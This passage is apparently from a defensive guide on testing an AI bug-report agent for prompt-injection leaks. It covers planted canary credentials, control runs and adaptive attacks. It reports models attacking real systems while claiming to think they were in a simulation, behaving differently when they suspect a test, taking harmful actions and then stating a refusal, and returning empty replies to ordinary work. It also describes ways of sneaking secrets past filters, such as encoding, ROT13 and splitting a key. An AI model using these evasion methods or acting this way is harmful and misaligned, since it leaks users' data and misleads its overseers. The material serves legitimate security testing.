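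The harness and the prompt may matter even more. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt than with the lighter set-up used for research. These experiments measured attacks on infrastructure, not leaks, and the effect might be much smaller for a different agent. Still, a team that tests its model in a home-made harness could learn almost nothing about the agent it plans to release.

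A reasonable rule is to match production in everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, including the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and file layout, and to use fakes for anything an attacker would want, including customer data, credentials and recipients. The team should write down the differences that remain and the leaks they could conceal.

| Difference from production | Leak it could hide | How to reduce the gap |
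|---|---|---|
| The mock comment tool only stores text | Notification emails, or an image link that sends data when someone opens the comment | Run some tests on the real code-hosting site with test accounts |
| The repository is small and clean | An old credential in a file that the test agent never opens | Copy the full file layout and put planted secrets where the real ones were |
| The runner has different software | A token that a routine step writes to a settings file | Build both runners from the same configuration |
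| Engineers wipe the agent's memory after every run | Hostile text from one session that takes effect in a later one | Run some tests over several sessions before wiping the memory |

The first of these remedies adds a risk. To use the real code-hosting site, engineers must add it to the list of permitted destinations, and outsiders can read what is posted on a public site. The limits on the agent's token must then keep the agent inside the test repository. It makes sense to run most tests against the mock and save the real site for the few questions engineers can't answer with the mock, still using only planted secrets.

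### When a model thinks it is in a test

A model may also behave differently when the setting looks like a test. It may print a key more freely than it would in production because the key appears to be fake. It may also refuse an injection that it would otherwise obey, because the test appears to be grading its caution. The second error is worse for a rollout decision because the company would release an agent that leaks.

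The best evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic's incidents, in which models mistook real systems for simulated ones. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, although these were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking and at first concluded that it had access to a replica of the entire internet.

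In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements as an account of what the models believed, but by September it no longer did. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic had also rerun the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So a model's stated belief about its surroundings may sometimes be an excuse for its behaviour rather than the reason for it.

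Models can recognise a safe re-creation of an incident as a simulation. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, in which that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world.

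These studies concern models told to attack, so they cannot show how often a bug-report agent would notice that it is in a test, but they do suggest how to design one. The copy should contain few clues, such as a machine called "test-runner", a repository created that morning or a planted key that looks like a placeholder. Because most web traffic is encrypted, a collector that impersonates outside sites needs its own certificates, and an agent that inspects them may realize it is in a test. Testers should also avoid false statements about the environment. Anthropic suspects that telling Claude it had no internet access, when it did, may have led the model to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

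Engineers can search the transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" and compare the leak rate in those runs with the rate in the rest. Models do not always write down what influences them, so a transcript without such remarks is only weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test. A more direct check, based on Anthropic's method of changing the evidence and running the model again, is to give the agent the same injection in two versions of the copy that differ only in one obvious sign of testing, such as a machine name that reveals the test. If the agent leaks less often when the sign is there, the model is reacting to it, and subtler clues may be lowering the leak rate in the other version as well.

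## How planted secrets reveal a leak

Once the copied pipeline has no route to real systems, engineers can plant secrets in it. Each secret is stored in only one place, so if it appears anywhere else, something must have read it from that place. For example, an engineer might write an invented key into a single settings file on the test machine. If the key later appears in one of the agent's comments, the engineer knows that the file's contents reached the comment, even if the agent's summary of the run doesn't mention it. A real key would be weaker evidence, because it could have come from any place that holds a copy. Several jobs may also use it every hour, so its appearance in a log may be routine.

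### Reading, sending and using a secret

Reading a secret, sending it and using it are different events that are easy to confuse. The bug-report agent reads a planted key when, for example, it lists its environment variables and the harness adds the list to the model's context. The agent sends the key when it includes it in a comment or a web request. Someone uses the key when they try to log in to the cloud service with it.

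None of these events has to lead to the next. An agent may list its variables to find a compiler version and then do nothing with the key. A publicly exposed key may also go unused for a while. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center planted AWS keys on GitHub and in the code of an online shop. Strangers tried the GitHub keys within minutes, but tried the shop's keys only days later.

The choice of planted secret matters in a rehearsal because there is no attacker to use it. If the test agent posts a key in a private copy of the repository, an alarm that triggers only when somebody uses the key will not go off, even though the agent has leaked it.

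### Which planted secret detects which event

The simplest type is an inert string, a random value in the format of a real key that grants no access. It triggers no alert by itself, so engineers have to search the agent's outputs for it. It is usually the best choice for a rehearsal because the search shows whether the agent sent the string, even if nobody tries to use it. If the engineers also search the results of the agent's tool calls, they can tell whether the agent read it.

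A planted cloud key that works is a real login to an empty account. The cloud provider logs attempts to use it, and a monitoring service watches the log. The key should have no permissions. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* recommends a rule that explicitly denies everything, since a permission granted elsewhere might otherwise apply to the key. AWS will still answer one request, to identify the key's owner, and that can be enough to detect a thief. In April 2025 an intruder stole secrets from the software company Grafana Labs through a vulnerable GitHub workflow, then ran a scanning tool called TruffleHog to find out which ones worked. The scanner made this request with a planted AWS key, which immediately triggered an alert to the security team, according to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025).

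A unique web address or host name raises an alarm when a program fetches the address or looks up the name. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser suggests putting a fake database host in a configuration file, or a fake tool server in an agent's settings with automatic connection turned off. An agent that copies the host name into a comment leaks it without setting off the alarm, although someone who reads the comment might set it off later by looking up the name.

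Decoy files and database entries are the usual way to detect that data has been read. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes a database record that triggers an alert whenever anyone queries it. Thinkst, the security company that runs the free Canarytokens service, offers decoy cloud resources that work in a similar way (*Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken*, 2025). Some decoy documents contain a link that an office program fetches when it opens the file. An agent that extracts the text with a script may never fetch the link, so a log of file access is more reliable for agents.

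| Planted secret | What raises the alarm | Event it detects | What the engineers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert string | A search of the outputs finds it | Sending, or reading if the search covers tool results | The exit it reached and the place it came from |
| Working cloud key | Someone presents it to the cloud service | Use | The time, the network address and the action attempted |
| Web address or host name | A program fetches it or looks it up | Use | The time and usually the network address |
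| Decoy file or database entry | Someone opens or queries it | Reading | The time and, with good logs, the account or program |

### One run with the bug-report agent

The engineers first create a separate key for each location and each run. For run 12, they make three inert strings that look like cloud keys. The "variable key" replaces the real cloud key in the job's environment variable. The "file key" goes into a settings file that a build step writes to the runner's copy of the repository. The step doesn't commit the file, because the repository is public and anyone can read it. The "store key" is in the pipeline's secrets store, under a name that no step in the agent's job requests.

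Testers record each planted key in a register, with its location, run number and expiry date, and keep the register where the agent cannot read it. Otherwise the agent could find all the keys there, and testers could no longer tell which location a leaked key came from.

Before the run, the team checks that it would notice a leak. An engineer pastes a spare string into a test comment, a log, a commit and a web request to the collector, then runs the search. If the search misses the string in one of these places, it would also miss a real leak there. To check a working cloud key, the engineer makes one harmless request with it and times the alert. Grafana Labs recommends triggering a few tokens after deployment, which also gives staff practice in responding.

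The engineers then run the agent and search every place a planted secret could end up, including deleted comments, notification emails, build artefacts, the agent's memory and the text sent to the model supplier. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, planted marked credentials in copies of three personal-agent platforms and searched nine output channels. Some agents kept a secret out of their reply, but the platform wrote it to a log. Others leaked a database password but hid an access key.

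They also found that a security measure can move a leak elsewhere. On one platform, the agent wrote notifications as free text and decided whether to include a credential. A hardened version of the platform made the agent fill in a form instead, and some models put the credential in the message field. An engineer who compared only the free text before and after the change would have thought the leak was fixed.

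Suppose the search after run 12 finds the file key in a public comment but doesn't find the other two planted secrets. The harness's record shows that the agent searched the repository for "upload" because the bug report mentioned a failed upload. The results included the line with the key, and the agent quoted that line in its comment. The leakage path therefore ran from the settings file through the search tool and the model to the comment. Removing the cloud key from the environment variable would not have prevented this leak.

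Other combinations have other explanations:

| Keys found in a comment | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Variable key only | The agent printed its environment |
| File key only | The agent opened or searched the settings file |
| Variable key and store key | Something in the job got into the secrets store |
| A key from run 11 | A cache or memory survived the clean-up |

The third row depends on where each key is stored. As in production, the test workflow copies the cloud key from the store into the variable, so the variable key exists in both places. The store key exists only in the store, so its appearance points to the store as the source of the leak. An agent that got into the store might still leak only one of the two keys, so engineers should check the tool calls before they settle on an explanation.

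Finally, they revoke any working keys, delete the strings and confirm that none remain. Grafana Labs replaces each token that has fired and keeps a record of the old one, since an attacker may reuse or sell it.

### Dreadnode and Tracebit

A company can write its own search and register, or it can use a product. Dreadnode and Tracebit are vendors, so their descriptions of these tools are also advertisements.

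Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)* describes how to test agents with inert tokens when testers have either of two levels of access. At one level, testers have only the agent's web address and a login, so they put the token in the injected text and try to make the agent send it to their collector. If the token arrives, the agent will follow injected instructions to send data out. The test cannot show whether the agent would reach a real secret, because it never had to find or read a stored one.

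At the second level, the customer plants a token in a variable, file or database and gives the testers only its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the token. The testers can then recognise a leak without having the token itself. But changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, so a token with its end cut off would not match. Dreadnode's register gives every token an expiry date, and testers can't close an assessment while any token is still live.

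Tracebit makes working keys for build jobs. Tracebit's *Detecting CI/CD supply chain attacks with canary credentials* explains that the first step of a job requests new AWS and SSH keys (SSH is a common way to log in to remote machines) and puts them where thieves look, including credential files, environment variables and the memory of the program that runs the job. If someone uses a key, the alert identifies the repository, workflow, job, code version and run, along with the network address the key was used from. The job's last step sends Tracebit a signal that the run finished normally, so any later use is suspicious. Tracebit (2026) recommends requesting the keys before any step that runs untrusted code.

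Tracebit tested planted keys against malicious code from Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised in March 2026. Tracebit first replaced the part of the code that sent stolen secrets to the attackers with one that printed them and used the planted keys in a request to AWS. The code collected the keys from the runner's memory, and the request raised the alarm. The test shows that the keys were where such code looks, but also that the alarm is raised only when a key is used, so without the added request the theft would have gone unnoticed.

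Dreadnode's second level fits the bug-report company's rehearsal more closely than Tracebit's keys, which are more useful after rollout, when a real thief may try them. To use them in the closed test network, engineers would also have to fetch the keys before cutting off the connection to Tracebit.

### Secrets that leave in disguise

A plain search finds a planted key only if the agent copies it exactly. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o to add a fake token to a web request in several forms, including reversed and encoded ones. The token got out in 56.7% of trials with no filter and in 50.0% with a filter that looked for the exact string. The filter stopped every plain copy but none of the disguised ones. A second filter, which reversed and decoded the text before searching, stopped all the forms its designers had expected. Rahman and Kim then tried ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter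 13 places along the alphabet. The second filter had no rule for it, and the token got through every time.

Unlike a filter, testers can search after the run and take as long as they like. In an injection test, they also wrote the hostile instruction, so they know whether it asked for a particular encoding. A good search undoes common encodings first. The audits in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) remove everything except letters and digits before looking for the secret, so added spaces and hyphens don't hide it. They also decode base64, a common way of representing data as ordinary characters.

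The model may also alter a few characters when it copies a planted secret. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by agents, includes a 28-character marker and a method for recognising damaged copies of it. A program slides a window of the marker's length along the text and finds the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn each stretch into the marker. It divides that number by the marker's length and subtracts the result from one. A copy with two wrong characters scores 1 − 2/28, or about 0.93. Engineers must choose a threshold that catches damaged copies without flagging ordinary text.

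Splitting a key across several comments defeats this method, since each piece scores low. Engineers can instead join all the outputs of a run and search for any eight consecutive characters of the key. If the key is long and random, a match is very unlikely to occur by chance. This search still misses a key that the agent reveals one letter at a time or spells out in words. Paraphrase is a bigger problem for a decoy customer record, because the agent can describe the customer without quoting anything. Engineers can search for each invented detail separately, such as an unusual street name.

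*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested a three-part system for detecting disguised and gradual leaks. The first part plants fake credentials in the model's context and scans the output for them. The second reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and tries to detect, before the model writes anything, that it is about to reveal a credential. The third estimates how much each reply reveals about the secret and adds up the estimates over the conversation.

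Scanning for planted credentials caught 30% of single-turn attacks from public collections and raised no false alarms. The activation monitor alone caught 88%, and the full system caught 94%, with false alarms on 1.8% of harmless prompts. To test gradual leaks, Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a little of the secret. Scanning each reply for planted credentials caught 6% of these conversations, while the running total caught 90%, on average by the ninth turn. The conversations that the running total missed leaked early and ended before it reached the limit. A single reply can add at most about 4.1 bits to the total and the limit was 10, so the method needs at least three replies to trigger a block.

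The second result is more useful to a tester, who can search the whole run as one text without using the estimator. But 50 conversations written by the researchers are weak evidence that the 90% would hold elsewhere. The system also ignores credentials in the arguments of tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. The bug-report agent posts its comments through a tool, so engineers would have to search its tool calls as well.

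*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two approaches on 126 scenarios in which an agent encoded sensitive data. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, checking the output scored 0.518 and monitoring the model's internals scored 0.918. A company that rents a closed model can't see its internals, but in a rehearsal it can treat every unexplained message to the collector as a possible leak and have someone read it, even if the search finds nothing.

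### Fakes that look fake

A planted key is less useful if the model recognises it as fake. Rahman and Kim used the fake token "SECRET_12345" in their trials on ChatGPT. In one variant, the model refused to reveal it, and its reply said the page contained only a placeholder. Nobody knows whether a realistic key would have changed the result, but testers can easily avoid that doubt by planting one.

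Weinberg (2026) argues in *PHANTOM* that fake credentials usually lack context. Fakes made from a template have nearly the right format, but a real key often sits beside the company's own service names, domains and comments. Weinberg's software adds these details, and the average score for fit with the organisation rose from 0.396 to 0.705. The evidence is weak because the scoring program rewarded the same kinds of details that the software added. The test covered 32 fakes per method, and the reported rise in "human acceptance" from 6.2% to 100% came from a formula, not human judges. The advice is still easy to follow. Dreadnode's tokens begin with "DN-CANARY", which makes them easy to find and delete but also lets the model recognise them as fakes. Engineers can keep that label in the register and give the key an ordinary name.

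A thief may also recognise a working AWS key as planted from the issuing account's number, which is encoded in the key and can be read without contacting AWS. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, collected about 500 free planted keys and found that they came from about half a dozen accounts. TruffleHog can now recognise such keys and avoid using them. Keys from the company's own account are harder to identify, and Grafana Labs reports that the paid version it used triggered an alert when the intruder ran TruffleHog.

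### False alarms and late alarms

Colleagues can also set off alarms, as some Grafana Labs employees did while looking around before the security team had announced the tokens. An announcement reduces such accidents but may warn a dishonest insider. According to Zeltser, planted web addresses cause the most false alarms because people click on links and automated jobs fetch any address they find.

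False alarms from secret scanners are harder to deal with. A company may run TruffleHog to find forgotten credentials, and the scanner tries each one to see whether it works, which sets off an alert if the credential was planted. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* describes a label for alerts that look like TruffleHog's and a button to ignore similar ones in future. But the intruder at Grafana Labs used the same scanner, so a company that ignored all TruffleHog alerts could have missed the theft. Exempting only the company's own scanner, identified by its network address and schedule, would be safer.

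The company's approved agents may also use planted keys. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate agent the correct key for a service, but the agent found a planted key on a debugging page, used that instead and lost its access. Tracebit promises "no false positives" in the instructions for its build-job keys, but accepts in *How do I verify an AI agent hasn't been hijacked* (2026) that a company's own coding agents will eventually trip a canary. In a rehearsal, such an alarm is a finding about the agent, and engineers can run the same task without hostile text to see whether the agent uses the key anyway.

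An alert about a planted AWS key can take between 2 and 30 minutes to pass through Amazon's logs, according to Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, so engineers who record the result as soon as the job ends may miss the alert. Snare, a set of decoys for AI agents, is faster. Its AWS decoy triggers an alert on the machine itself when a program looks up the credential, before any request to AWS, according to obormot's *Honeypots for AI Agents*.

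A planted key may also fail to raise an alert. Temporary AWS keys last at most 36 hours and raise no alert after they expire, so they would not have revealed the delayed attempts to use the online shop's keys. A permanent key avoids this problem, but if it raises an alert after two years, nobody knows when the leak happened. AWS also leaves some requests out of its activity log. A separate record shows when each permanent key was last used, and Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) explains that the company compares this record with the log to catch unlogged use. Tracebit knows of no such record for temporary keys.

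### Why silence is weak evidence

A planted key that turns up in a public comment proves that a leakage path exists. A run without an alarm proves much less, because the agent may never have encountered the key. Ghifiardi let a small model attack an imitation web service that contained a real weakness and several decoys. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them, took the real key and reached the protected records in six requests. When Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a planted one, another small model used it in 19 of 20 sessions.

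Vendors report better results for decoys in other settings. In Tracebit's *AI agents vs canaries*, AI agents attacked an AWS account 951 times, and canaries gave a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of runs. Those agents were trying to gain administrator rights, which may have led them to explore more of the account. A bug-report agent has a narrower task and may never open an unrelated file, so planted keys should replace the real ones in the places it looks while doing its work.

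Chauhan and Revankar give a rough formula for the chance of catching a thief who finds real and planted credentials together. If the thief picks one at random from m real credentials and k planted ones, the chance that it is planted is k/(m + k). With one real key and three planted keys, the chance is 75%. It drops if a label or setting shows which key is real. A test copy should contain no real credentials, which removes this source of misses, but only if the engineers found every place where production keeps a secret. They can check by running an ordinary secret scanner on the agent's outputs, which may find a credential that nobody planted, such as the job's own access token.

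The agent can also fail to leak data for reasons unrelated to caution. In one of Ghifiardi's trials with several agents, all 90 attempts to export records went to an address that did not exist. No records got out, but a more capable model might have found the right address.

The planted key raised an alarm in all but one of the 20 sessions. In that session, the model opened the page with the planted key, then tried to export the records with a different key that the service did not recognise. After the service refused, the model kept requesting a nonexistent debugging page until it ran out of turns. A tester who looked only at the alarm would have recorded a pass, although the model had read the secret and tried to take the data.

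When a search finds no leaked key after a run, engineers should check in the logs that the hostile text reached the model and whether the agent opened the location of the planted key. They should also check that the search can find a test string placed in each output channel. If the hostile text never reached the model or the search fails this test, the run is inconclusive and they should repeat it. If the agent read the key and did not leak it, the run counts in the agent's favour, though even 20 such runs would be compatible with a leak rate of about 16%.

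## How a controlled prompt-injection test is designed

An injection test puts a harmless version of an attacker's instruction in something the agent reads, to see whether the agent leaks a planted key. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for such tests, describes the usual test as a pair of tasks. The user task is ordinary work, such as sorting a bug report. The injection task is the attacker's goal, with a rule for deciding whether the attacker reached it.

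### Entry points

Testers begin by listing the agent's entry points. *LivePI* (2026), a set of standard tests for agents, lists emails, group-chat messages, local files, web pages, replies from other programs, items in a code repository and executable files. For the bug-report agent, the list would include the title and text of a new report, later comments, attached crash logs, the reporter's display name and any web page the agent opens from a link in a report. If the company accepts code from outsiders, the repository also belongs on the list, because the agent searches it.

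Testers then ask who can write to each place. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to test their security, set two conditions for the entry points in its tests for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Any malicious outsider had to have a reasonable way to reach the place, and the place had to accept text of any length. The bug-report company should adopt the access condition, since a test that requires an employee's login measures a different risk. It should probably drop the length condition, because the model also reads short fields such as report titles and display names.

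Some entry points are easy to miss because they look like part of the agent. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and attacked agents inside them. Hostile text worked more often in tool descriptions and skills (packaged instructions) than in ordinary data such as emails. The bug-report company writes its own tool descriptions, so a stranger can't change them. A company that installs tools or skills from outside should test those too.

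### A forbidden action that does no harm

The testers next choose an action for the hostile text to request. The agent must be able to perform it with its tools, no ordinary bug report should call for it, and the testers must be able to see whether it happened. Suitable actions include adding a made-up label to an unrelated report and copying a planted key into a comment.

It is useful to test both whether an injected instruction can make the agent add a label and whether one can make it post the planted key. If the agent adds the label but never posts the key, it does follow strangers' instructions, and something else prevented the leak. The agent may have refused to share anything that looked like a credential, or it may never have found the key. A company that ran only the key test might conclude that the model was cautious when the search tool had returned the wrong file.

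Testers should judge the result by the state of the test system rather than the agent's account of what it did. Chen and colleagues gave each task a small program that checks, for example, whether the data arrived in the attacker's account. They found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it, so anyone who read only the final message would have recorded a refusal. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, used their own server's log as the check. Each version of the hostile text pointed to a different address, so an incoming request showed that the secret had leaked and which version had worked.

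The definition of a successful attack has to fit the agent's job. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it. That rule makes sense for an assistant whose user reads every reply and might step in. Nobody reads the bug-report agent's comments before they appear, so a leaked key counts as a successful attack even if the agent says it is posting one.

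### The same task without the injection

Each test needs a control, which is the same task without the hostile text. Rahman and Kim's pairs of clean and poisoned pages are a good model. The bug-report testers can submit one report twice, once with the hostile paragraph and once with a harmless paragraph of the same length in its place. Deleting the paragraph instead would also change the report's length, which may itself affect the agent's behaviour.

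| Control run | Run with the injection | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the report, no leak | Leaks the key | The injection caused the leak |
| Leaks the key | Leaks the key | The agent leaks this key without an attacker |
| Sorts the report, no leak | Sorts the report, no leak | The agent resisted, provided the hostile text reached the model |
| Fails to sort the report | No leak | Something in the agent or the copy does not work, so the pair is inconclusive |

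The same reading applies to a batch of pairs, which proves more than a single one.

The outcome in the last row can be mistaken for good security. In tests by Reco, a security vendor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received nearly identical safety scores. Opus 4.8 usually explained what was wrong with the injected instruction and declined. Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 61% of cases, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply leaks nothing, but it also leaves the bug report unsorted. The control runs show whether the agent returns empty replies only to hostile text or to ordinary reports as well.

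As a further control, Chen and colleagues gave the agents the malicious goals as direct requests, and almost all the agents refused. Many agents carried out the same goals when they arrived through the prepared attacks, so the agents had not complied because they regarded the goals as acceptable. The bug-report testers can run the same control by directly asking the agent to post the planted key. The made-up label is unsuitable for this control because adding labels is the agent's job, so it should comply with a direct request.

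In *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, Kota (2026) suggests a test without an attacker. Testers give the agent one narrow task, such as summarising a contract in a named folder, and put invented records in adjacent folders. They add confusing file names and an ambiguous request, then check whether the agent asks before looking further. For the bug-report agent, this would catch accidental leaks that hostile text never triggers.

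### One change at a time

Suppose a hostile instruction fails in the text of a report, and a reworded version succeeds in an attached crash log. The testers can't tell whether the location or the wording made the difference. They should test exactly the same text in both places, and change the wording in a separate comparison. Salbego calls this approach an "isolated-variable method" in the subtitle of *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (2026).

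In one experiment, Rahman and Kim took a hostile page that always worked on GPT-4o and changed only a short justification and the name of the field where the model was supposed to put the token. The token leaked in all 10 trials with the original name, but in none of the 20 trials with names that marked it as a credential. The vocabulary of passwords and keys seems to have made the model more careful. A test may therefore be too easy for the agent if its hostile text openly calls the planted secret a key.

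Results also vary between identical tests. Rahman and Kim ran the same set of attacks on GPT-4o twice, and the token leaked in 51 of 160 trials (32%) in one run and 64 of 160 (40%) in the other. A team that added a new rule to the prompt between two such runs could easily have credited the rule with the difference. Testers need to repeat the test on both versions they are comparing, and the number of repeats depends on how small a difference they want to detect.

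Every repeat should start from the same state, so a script should reset the copy and plant a new key before each run. Alternating control runs with injected ones also makes sense. If the team did all its control runs in the morning and the supplier updated the model at noon, any change in behavior caused by the update would look like an effect of the injection.

### What to save from each run

The trace of a run should combine the harness's full record with the firewall and collector records. Testers can then measure two rates that a pass-or-fail result would mix up. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent tries to carry out the planted instruction. The delivery rate is the share in which the planted secret reaches an exit that an outsider could read. If the agent tries to post the key in 8 of 20 runs and a filter catches it in 6 of them, the attempt rate is 40% and the delivery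 rate is 10%. The company then knows it is relying on the filter, which a disguised key might get past.

Testers can also use the trace to find out why an attack failed. When an attack from Chen and colleagues' software fails, a second program checks the trace to determine whether the agent rejected the hostile text or never read it. If the agent never opened the crash log, for example, the testers should change the task so that it requires reading the log before they try again.

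### The test record

A test is more useful if a colleague can repeat it six months later. Kota, writing in VentureBeat, proposes a standard record for this purpose. The work begins with a boundary that somebody can check. "The agent protects secrets" is too vague. "No value from the job's settings file appears in a comment, link, tool call or other output" gives the tester something to look for. A completed record for the bug-report agent might look like this:

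| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data state | A planted key in the settings file, a fresh copy of the repository, empty memory |
| Actor and authorisation | An outsider with an ordinary account, who may open reports and nothing more |
| Trigger | A new report with a crash log that contains a disguised request for the contents of the settings file |
| Expected behaviour | The agent labels the report and asks for missing details, and the key stays out of all outputs |
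| Objective check | A search for the key, whole, partial or encoded, in comments, emails, logs and the collector's records |
| Severity | High, because anyone can read the comments |
| Versions | The model, prompt, harness, workflow file and access rules |
| Owner | The engineer who must fix a failure |
| Changes that force a rerun | A new model, prompt, tool or permission, or a new way of showing attachments to the model |

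Teams are most likely to leave the last field blank, though it may be the most useful. For an assistant that searches documents, Kota would rerun the test after any change to the model, the search index, how documents are added to it, the access rules, the citation policy or the program that displays the answer. The display program matters because a change in how it shows links could create or remove a way for data to leak, even if the model stays the same. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that text in a public Slack channel could lead Slack's AI to put private information into a link. Slack fixed the problem and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

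Kota also cites VentureBeat's surveys, in which roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before deployment had released an AI agent or feature that passed the tests and later failed. The surveys cover failures of every kind, so they don't show how many involved prompt injection.

### How much depends on the wording

The hostile text is the hardest part to choose. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one successful injection and tried each ten times on GPT-4o. The average leak rate was 52%, but individual paraphrases ranged from 0% to 100%, so a team that tested only one could have reported a rate far from the average. An attacker who picked three of the five at random would have had about a 96% chance of picking at least one that worked.

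Rahman and Kim then tried to predict which wordings would work. They expected the model to leak the token if the page asked for a field that the token would naturally fill, so they wrote 13 new pages of this kind. None worked in 130 trials, and they dropped the idea. But when they put some of the same kinds of field into the page that had worked before, the token leaked in 10 of 40 trials. The structure of the page mattered in ways they could not explain. A tester can therefore try a dozen original attacks without success on an agent that is still vulnerable to a small edit of a known attack.

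Defences can be just as sensitive to wording. Rahman and Kim added a rule to GPT-4o's instructions that listed ways of giving away the token and forbade sending it "in any form". The leak rate for the reworded attacks fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. When they removed the general phrase but kept the list, the token leaked in 39 of 80 trials. A company that edited the prompt to fix a leak, then reran only the attack that had exposed it, could wrongly believe the problem had gone. It should retest with wordings that whoever wrote the new rule has not seen.

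An attack wording that works on one model may fail on another. One of Rahman and Kim's attacks succeeded in every trial on GPT-4o but never on the smaller GPT-4o mini. Another succeeded in 85% of trials on GPT-4o mini but never on GPT-4o. These are old models, and each agent made only a single decision, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The results are still useful because success varied too much between wordings for any one wording to represent the rest.

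Rall and colleagues tested more wordings but repeated each one fewer times. Their agent could search the web and read an invented company's files, which included a secret about a project. They asked it to summarise a blog post containing instructions hidden as white text on a white background. They used 89 basic attacks in 12 versions each, or 1,068 attacks per model. The share that extracted the secret ranged from 72.4% for Grok 4 to zero for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. The number of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, did not predict the result.

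Most of the 12 versions were disguises, such as a translation into Hindi, a rewritten text or an encoding. The undisguised version had the highest success rate, at just over 12% across all models. No model seems to have decoded the version in binary digits. A heavily disguised attack can therefore fail because the model did not understand it, so its failure is not evidence that the model resists injection. Disguises may still get hostile text past a filter, but this experiment did not include one. Rall and colleagues ran each attack only once and note that repeated tries would probably have succeeded more often.

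### Fixed sets and adaptive attacks

Most published figures come from a fixed set of hostile texts written in advance. A fixed set takes little work to use and makes comparisons fair, because every model or version faces the same attacks. The main objection, made in *AutoPI*, is that such a set only measures resistance to attacks written at one point in time, while a real attacker reacts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the injection based on how the agent or its defences responded to earlier tries. According to *AutoPI*, adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned good results on fixed sets.

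A real attacker's ability to adapt depends partly on the agent. The bug-report agent posts its answers in public, so an attacker can read its comment on one report and then submit another with revised text. A job applicant who hides text in a CV learns only whether an invitation arrives, perhaps weeks later. The case for adaptive testing is therefore stronger for the bug-report agent, and testers should be free to read its comments between attempts, as an outsider could.

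In the large public competition, 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Participants could see the agent's full conversation, which real attackers usually can't, and this may have raised the rates. But an attack also had to meet the rule about concealment, which lowered the rates.

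The organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on others in 44% to 81% of cases, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A company that builds a fixed test set from old attacks, most of them aimed at weaker models, may therefore overestimate its agent's resistance. A better test set would use attacks that have succeeded against a strong recent model.

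Adapting an attack to the defence does not always help the attacker much. *SIEVE* (2025) describes a defence that scores an agent's actions. Its designers had another model, Kimi K2.6, rewrite attacks against it, and gave that model the scoring rules, the threshold and a record of how the defence had handled the original attack. Attacks succeeded 5.94% of the time before the rewriting and 7.5% after it. But the model could rewrite each attack only once, without feedback on the result, and could change the wording but not the entry point or the target action. The small rise shows that the defence can withstand one well-informed rewrite, but the test did not measure how it would perform against repeated rewrites.

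Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their software revised each attack up to ten times until it defeated a stand-in agent, usually one running GPT-5.1. They then used the finished attacks on the other agents without further revision. In 1,998 tasks with injected text, the attacks succeeded between 17.7% and 55.7% of the time, depending on the agent. An attacker who revised them for a specific agent would probably succeed more often. The comparison may also be unfair to agents that resemble the stand-in. Chen and some of these colleagues work for Virtue AI, an AI security company with an interest in showing that agents need protection.

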